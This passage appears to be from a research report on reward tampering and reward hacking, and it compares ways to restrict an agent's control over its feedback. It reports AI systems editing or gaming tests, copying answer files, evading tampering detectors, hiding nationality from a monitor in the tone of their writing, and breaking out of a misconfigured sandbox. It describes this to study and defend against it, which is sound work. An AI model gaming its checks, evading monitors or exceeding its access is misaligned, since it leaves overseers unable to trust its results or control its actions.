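A belief-based reward has two main requirements. The beliefs must represent progress on the task, which we can expect only if observations sometimes reveal that progress. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. Both are hard to ensure when the beliefs are patterns of activity in a large network. Wen and colleagues' probe showed that reading beliefs from such patterns can be unreliable.

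The predictive model also has to be accurate. Hibbard plays down this problem in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, pointing out that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler failures, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. That is fair for gross errors, but small errors can matter too if the agent searches for plans that benefit from them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on large sets of policies, an imperfect predictive model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies guarantees that a safe imperfect reward exists, but not a safe imperfect predictive model. The paper does show that the harm stays below a chosen limit if the agent plans only a short way ahead.

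A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already summarized the history. Everitt and colleagues leave open which kind of reward is easier to train, and suggest that the best reward might use both beliefs and history.

### Full control over observations

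In the extreme case, an agent can give its reward function any input. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box to study this case. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs a program the agent chooses. At first it passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can make it output anything. The agent can then produce any observation whatever the state of the world, so the 2e limit is useless.

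They considered idealized agents with unlimited computing power. One of them seeks reward, which arrives as part of its observation and can be at most 1. If P is the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, using the box is worth at least P. If the agent expects an average reward of R without the box, ignoring the box is worth at most

P · R + (1 − P)

since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − R). That is 67% if R is 0.5, and 91% if R is 0.9. An agent that already earns a high reward needs to be surer of the box, but exploration can make it as sure as necessary.

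An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations will also use the box to fake the observations that count as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations will use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a lasting reason to avoid the box, since it learns nothing from observations it made up. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't help a developer who wants a robot to tidy rooms, because learning about a room is a different goal from tidying it.

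Other agents do have some reason to keep their observations accurate, because they rely on them. An agent can't see where it is going if the fake diamonds cover its view. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect a weaker incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function share observations than when they have separate ones.

This protection is limited. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can fake the part of its observation that contains the reward and leave the rest alone, so it loses no information. An agent that has to blind itself might first make itself safe, for example by hiding or eliminating threats, and then use the box. In the gridworld, the agent doesn't need to see anything once it knows the way to the goal area. In practice, a language-model agent's observations are often separate from its reward model's. For example, the agent can leave an error out of the report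 its reward model reads and still have the error message in its own context.

### Influence over the labels

A policy can also influence the labels its reward model learns from. Unlike a false observation, which misleads the reward model about the present case, a corrupted label can change how it scores many later cases. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that lets an AI system manage its services and learn residents' preferences through a website. The system discovers that it can submit preferences itself and soon approves all its own actions. Repair rounds would make this worse, because each one would train the reward model on more of the system's own approvals.

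Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns 10 points and becoming a doctor earns 1, but the child earns points only for the career the parent names. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the higher reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the agent's actions change which reward it should expect to learn. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the right reward depends only on facts about the world, and asking only reveals it.

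They built a small gridworld in which an agent starts next to the father and two squares from the mother. The agent loses 0.1 points each turn. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one, which pursues the reward it *would* have learned by going straight to the mother.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it credits itself with | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
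|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent can already predict that answer, but it counts the money at half value until it asks. It therefore scores higher by its own measure if it never asks. When the mother would say "banker", the agent asks her even though it can already predict her answer, because the reward counts only after she gives it. The counterfactual agent avoids both mistakes because it gains nothing by choosing whom to ask or whether to ask. But it requires a model that can predict what people would have said, and a developer who can define "asking" and "the mother" precisely.

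Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the process is almost certainly riggable. People do modify the process during online feedback and repair rounds, but the warning is about agents that plan for the reward function they will eventually have. In ordinary RLHF, the current reward model scores each output, so a policy gets no direct reward for influencing a later reward model. Everitt and Hutter show that an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt future labels if it judges its plans by the current reward model and ignores how later changes to that model will affect its own behavior.

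The drawback is that such an agent doesn't anticipate corrections. If it has learned that people object to stealing but its reward model hasn't, it may steal anyway and stop only after the next update. It can also corrupt labels by accident and then keep doing so because the corrupted labels reward it. A developer can make this less likely by collecting some labels about situations the agent isn't in, which it has less opportunity to influence, and checking them against the rest. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) recalls an earlier proof that no agent can do well in general if its reward signal may be corrupt, and that richer data about the signal is the way to overcome this.

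## Ways of limiting control and what each costs

A developer can restrict a policy in many ways, from keeping it close to its starting point to scoring actions it never carries out. Stricter methods don't always have greater downsides. Removing a file of answers from an agent's workspace has almost no downside, while a mild penalty on every output can make a chatbot noticeably less helpful.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

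A KL penalty and early stopping are the mildest restrictions. Neither rules out any particular output, and even a small KL distance can allow rare, extreme ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can earn an enormous average reward at almost no KL distance if the reward has a heavy tail. This means that extreme scores are much more common than they would be in, say, a normal distribution. The policy then only has to produce an extreme output occasionally. Suppose the starting policy has a probability of 1/t² of producing an output that the reward model overrates by t points. A policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains 10 points on average, whatever t is. If the tail is light, the starting probability falls much faster, for instance as exp(−t), and the same gain requires a large KL distance:

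| Size of the error | How often the new policy makes use of it | KL distance, heavy tail | KL distance, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | Once in 100 outputs | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million points | Once in 100,000 outputs | 0.00015 nats | 10 nats |

When the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, a larger error makes the exploit easier to carry out and harder to notice. Someone who read 1,000 outputs would have a 1% chance of seeing an exploit that appears once in 100,000.

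A cap on the reward limits how much a rare output can add to the average. If no score can exceed 10 points, an output that appears once in 100 samples adds at most 0.1 points. But the policy can no longer learn which of the outputs that would score above the cap is best.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two small reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would score as high as possible on one of the models. The starting policy was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring text they found that using it in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. They warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

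Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a different weakness in the KL penalty, which usually keeps a policy close to a model that predicts what trusted people would do. Such a model has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because its examples can't rule them out. The researchers prove that this makes the penalty unreliable for controlling an advanced agent. The systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave the theory some support.

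Even when the KL penalty works, it also limits useful learning, because it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without the penalty. Without it, reinforcement learning raised the model's helpfulness score from 44.8 to 79.2, but sycophancy, measured by how often the model gave up correct answers when a user disagreed, rose from 34.1% to 67.6%. With it, helpfulness rose to 70.1 and sycophancy to 53.8%. The penalty prevented about two-fifths of the increase in sycophancy, but also about a quarter of the increase in helpfulness.

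Limiting how much more likely each output can become gives a firmer guarantee than limiting the average distance. Best-of-n sampling, for instance, can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. The tidying robot in the earlier example used the photograph once in a billion attempts. Best-of-1,000 sampling would raise that to at most once in a million, however high the photograph scored.

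Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied a related method called quantilization in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). The agent explores, then picks at random from the places where the reward exceeds some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest reward. They tested it in a gridworld with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one faulty tile that reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary agent spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile and averaged a true reward of 0.01. The quantilizing agent averaged 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold, with large differences between runs.

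Quantilization works only if most high scores are deserved. Beigi and colleagues counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine solutions among high-scoring responses to coding tasks. A random choice among those responses would almost always be an exploit.

### Withholding reward from suspicious responses

A more selective restriction is to withhold reward only from responses that look like exploits. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, leaves the reward model frozen and changes the reward to

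r(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

Here A is the probability that the response is genuine, as estimated by a trained detector called the auditor, and γ sets the severity of the penalty. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. With γ at 2, a response with an A of 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one with an A of 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula makes sense only for positive scores, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it almost to zero.

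The researchers train the auditor against a language model called the hacker. The hacker is rewarded for responses that the frozen reward model scores highly and the auditor classifies as genuine. The auditor is trained to distinguish these responses from ones that people preferred. It takes the reward model's internal activity as input, which can contain information that the final score leaves out. The training also reuses earlier attacks that fooled the auditor, so that it doesn't lose the ability to detect them.

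Some of the hacker's responses are good, so the method selects only those that outscore the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. It measures how unusual the difference is by comparing directions in the reward model's internal activity.

Once the auditor is ready, a new policy trains on the adjusted reward. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on coding tasks | Coding tasks solved |
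|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA prevented most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same attacks, which is the closest thing in the table to a repair round. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy eventually gets around. But the reward model was retrained for only one round, apparently without new human labels, so this comparison doesn't show how ARA would do against several rounds of careful labeling.

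The auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of responses, depending on the task and the type of error. It also reordered good responses, so the policy had a less accurate guide to which one was best. The correlation between their ranks before and after the adjustment was 0.58 to 0.75, where 1 would mean no change. Raising γ above 2 or 3 reduced exploits further but suppressed too many genuine responses.

#### Policies that learn to evade the detector

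The auditor can still learn while the hacker attacks it, but it is then frozen, and the new policy can earn reward by finding whatever the auditor misses. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to remain effective because it has already trained against a hacker that tried to evade it. Their results support this for runs of the length they tested, although the policy still cheated on coding tasks almost five times as often as before training.

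The auditor is weaker against kinds of exploits it wasn't trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at recognizing answers that exploited a preference for length, and vice versa. But when one of the two domains was coding, an auditor trained on the other ranked a genuine response above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A frozen detector can fail badly when an agent trains against it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a 3D world where, as in the later experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, an agent could change its reward by moving two blocks. Uesato's team trained a detector on examples of tampering and penalized whatever it flagged. The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that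 did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without setting off the detector enough to end the episode.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector only to decide whether to release a system, so that the policy isn't rewarded for evading it. This doesn't protect the training itself, and it works less well if the developer keeps training new policies until one passes, because that also selects for policies that the detector misses. If the detector is part of the reward, people would have to repair it much as they would a reward model, by labeling responses that it wrongly classified as genuine.

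### Protecting the tests and the grader

Blocking access to the evaluation can take less work than judging every output. The best measurements come from software tasks, where the reward often comes from tests or a grading program rather than a learned model. The agent usually works on the same computer that holds the files used to judge it, so it may be able to edit them or read the answers.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating. Even when the prompt told it to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on real software projects. The researchers then compared three levels of access:

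| Access to tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Common | Baseline |
| Read only | Prevents editing, but not other tricks | Performance stays high |
| None | Falls almost to zero | Performance drops |

Hiding the tests deprives honest agents of information about what the code should do. Read-only access keeps that information available. It worked particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. GPT-5 cheated in more varied ways. In one case, it wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so contradictory tests both passed.

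Limiting feedback involves a similar trade-off. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and see which tests failed, the average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on impossible tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help can partly replace a restriction. It reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

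*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides the clearest comparison before and after such changes. It tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. The original setup followed common practice, with grading scripts and other task files in the agent's workspace. The protected version limited file access, locked the files used in grading, checked each step and randomized intermediate results.

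| | Runs with an exploit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Protected setup | 0.8% | 82.8% |

The difference in tasks solved could be due to chance. Protecting the grading process was the most effective single measure, reducing exploits by 41.5%, while limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to search a large log but found a file that already contained the answers and copied them. When Thaman made that file inaccessible, o3 searched the log as intended. The restriction had no downside in that case because the search didn't require the file.

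These results are for finished models, not for policies trained in the protected setup and rewarded for getting around it. Training may make the problem harder. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. All 13 models also used more exploits on harder versions of the tasks, where honest solutions took about twice as many steps. Thaman expects protective measures to bring diminishing returns unless developers keep improving them as models become more capable.

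#### Protection during training

Developers now use similar restrictions in large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair a software library but tried to download a newer version that might contain the fix. The developers cut off network access and removed leftover files that revealed solutions. They then used an agent to search the new setup for exploits, which is equivalent to testing a repaired reward model with a fresh attack.

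Broad restrictions can block honest work. For example, an agent may need the network to install software for its task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that an open network leaks the fix, while a blocked one limits what the agent can do. It reports fixing recoverable solutions in 14 collections of training environments, but hidden results or blocks on honest work in 23. If a block makes a correct solution score zero, the policy learns to avoid that solution.

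More precise rules reduce this drawback. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) used rules based on exploits its developers had observed, and kept the software that tasks legitimately needed available. When a rule blocks an action, the agent gets a message and can continue another way. However, such rules cover only exploits someone has already seen. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends giving agents full permissions within their workspace and keeping the answers out of it, because tight permissions can make a task difficult for uninteresting reasons.

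#### When the boundary fails

A separate grader is safe only if the agent can't access the system it runs on. A flaw in an early version of a task in *Incident-Arena* (2026) let an agent run code on the system that graded it.

A failed boundary can also harm people who have nothing to do with the training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases where Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

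The incidents show the danger of relying on one barrier, although the models weren't trying to fool a reward model. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its released models, so few other protections remained when the isolation failed. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it treats secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary protections.

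The failures were also hard to find afterward. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. A developer should therefore test a boundary directly before putting a capable model behind it, for example by trying to reach an outside address from within.

### Separating an action from the feedback on it

When an agent must be able to affect its own feedback, a developer can change which actions the feedback applies to, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with it.

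Everitt and colleagues showed in 2017 why an agent that learns from ordinary rewards has trouble detecting faulty ones. Suppose a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot learns about the shower's value only while it is in the shower, so it never gets a reliable report that contradicts the faulty one. They prove that if any reward could be wrong in any way, every learning method has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst possible method.

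The situation improves if the robot can learn about one place while it is in another, which the researchers call decoupled feedback. It might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. They prove that an idealized agent can eventually learn the true rewards if it can learn about each place from either

- at least one place where it knows that feedback is reliable, or
- more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could have faulty feedback.

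If at most one place is faulty, three sources are enough, because at least two of them will be right. The proof also assumes that the agent can always get from one place to another.

In this model, errors depend on where the agent is, so decoupled feedback can correct for a faulty sensor but not for a mistake that people make everywhere. For example, if the person in the kitchen wrongly believes that robots should spend all day in the shower, asking from other rooms won't help.

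#### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues turned this idea into a practical training method called decoupled approval. At each step, the method samples two actions independently from the policy. It carries out one and submits the other to a supervisor for approval. Training uses only this approval, which should account for the action's long-term consequences.

Suppose an agent can work, which deserves an approval of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to whatever score arrives next. If training scores the action the agent carries out, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. If the scored action is instead chosen separately from the one carried out, and the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 points to every score. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favors working because the extra points are the same for both.

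The researchers tested the method in their apple-collecting world:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards that the agent could change | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not change | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval performed nearly as well as a fully protected reward, and the remaining 6% was probably accidental contact with the blocks. Most of the improvement came from training on approval, even before decoupling, because an agent trained this way considers only the current step and has no reason to look for chances to tamper. The agent still pushed the blocks when they were in its way, and decoupling removed the reward for doing that.

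In this experiment, a network trained on the true rewards gave all the approval. People would find giving approval harder, because they would have to judge actions the agent never carried out. Tampering also adds noise to the scores even when it cancels out on average, so training may need more scores. The researchers ran about 100 million steps and say such methods need to learn from far less human feedback.

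The method also assumes that tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because an action might raise only its own score. This is a particular problem for chatbots, because a persuasive but false answer influences the label given by the person who reads it. Asking about an answer that the chatbot never sends to a user doesn't help, since the labeler still has to read it.

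### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Looking only one step ahead had already prevented most of the tampering in the apple experiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a method for exploits that take several steps. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximize

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

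while a MONA agent learns to maximize

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later, but it must not depend on what actually happens. The agent can then learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but gets no reward for setting up an exploit whose benefits the overseer doesn't foresee.

One test was a gridworld where an agent has to push a box into a hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push two boxes into the hole and earn 2 points instead of 1, minus 0.01 per step. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed in a single box because the approval gave it no reason to block the camera.

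In another experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The researchers rewarded the model for writing correct tests, but not for covering every case, and then used those tests to score the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then poor programs that passed them. Its reward rose while its performance on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act like a bad programmer, which may have affected how it learned.

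The most worrying result came from a task in which the model had to summarize loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then use only the summary to accept or reject each one. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances more favorably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant, and the monitor almost never detected this.

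The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed the nationality in an application, its performance stayed the same, while the ordinary agent's fell sharply. Both agents had received the same rewards, and the only difference was that ordinary training also rewarded the summary for the success of the later decision.

#### The cost of ignoring results

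MONA stops working if results influence the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, the approval for a summary depended on how well a separate, frozen model performed using it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because that helped the frozen model reach the rewarded decision.

A serious drawback of this restriction is that a developer can't use actual results to find out which early steps were good. Training won't teach the agent to use a brilliant plan that its overseer considers a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. The overseer's judgment doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the gridworld, agents that looked a few steps ahead could still learn the intended behavior from fairly inaccurate approval, but looking too far ahead brought the exploit back.

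MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. A chatbot can still flatter its user in one reply, and a programmer can still write code that recognizes specific tests. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but they require more judgments and give the agent less freedom.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers should first improve monitoring and correct the reward after noticing exploits, and use MONA only where people can't recognize the exploits or can't accept even a few hidden failures. Their language-model tests had only two steps. The runs in the incidents Anthropic investigated each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which leaves much more room for exploits that develop over many steps.

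### Choosing between restriction and repair

Restricting an agent's access is better than another round of repairing the reward model when the agent can do good work without that access. An agent that searches logs doesn't need a file of answers, and one that writes code doesn't need to edit its grader. Labeling examples of exploits that depend on this access might teach the reward model to recognize some of them, but removing the access prevents them all, as long as the agent can't get around the restriction.

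Repairing the reward model is better than limiting control when exploits and good work use the same means. A chatbot can flatter a user with the same words it would use for deserved praise, so a developer can't block one without blocking the other. People can often tell the two apart, and similar examples of each can teach the reward model the difference. The same goes for length, lists and technical language.

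The choice also depends on whether people can recognize the failure. If the agent has hidden an error from the log, the developer has to improve the record or stop the agent from changing it. Even a complete record may not reveal exploits like the hidden nationalities, so for those it makes more sense to stop rewarding the summary for later results.

Another reason to switch is that the same flaw keeps returning after several rounds of correct labels, in which case another thousand examples may not be worth collecting. Even a single failure can justify switching if it could do serious harm, because repair usually starts after the policy has misbehaved. An agent that could attack real computers should be confined within a tested boundary before anyone collects labels on its behavior.

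No restriction can remove all of an open-ended assistant's control over what its evaluator sees. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and could raise its scores by gradually making the user easier to please. A developer can protect the stored ratings and keep an independent record of the assistant's actions, but the reward still measures the opinion of a user the assistant has to talk to. Preventing all influence on the user would also prevent the assistant from giving advice.

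A developer can still remove forms of control the assistant doesn't need. If the assistant books a flight, the developer can give the reward model the airline's confirmation instead of the assistant's report. The assistant would still choose which flights to show and how to describe them, and people would have to judge whether it did so fairly. That leaves fewer failures to repair, most of them in behavior that people can see.
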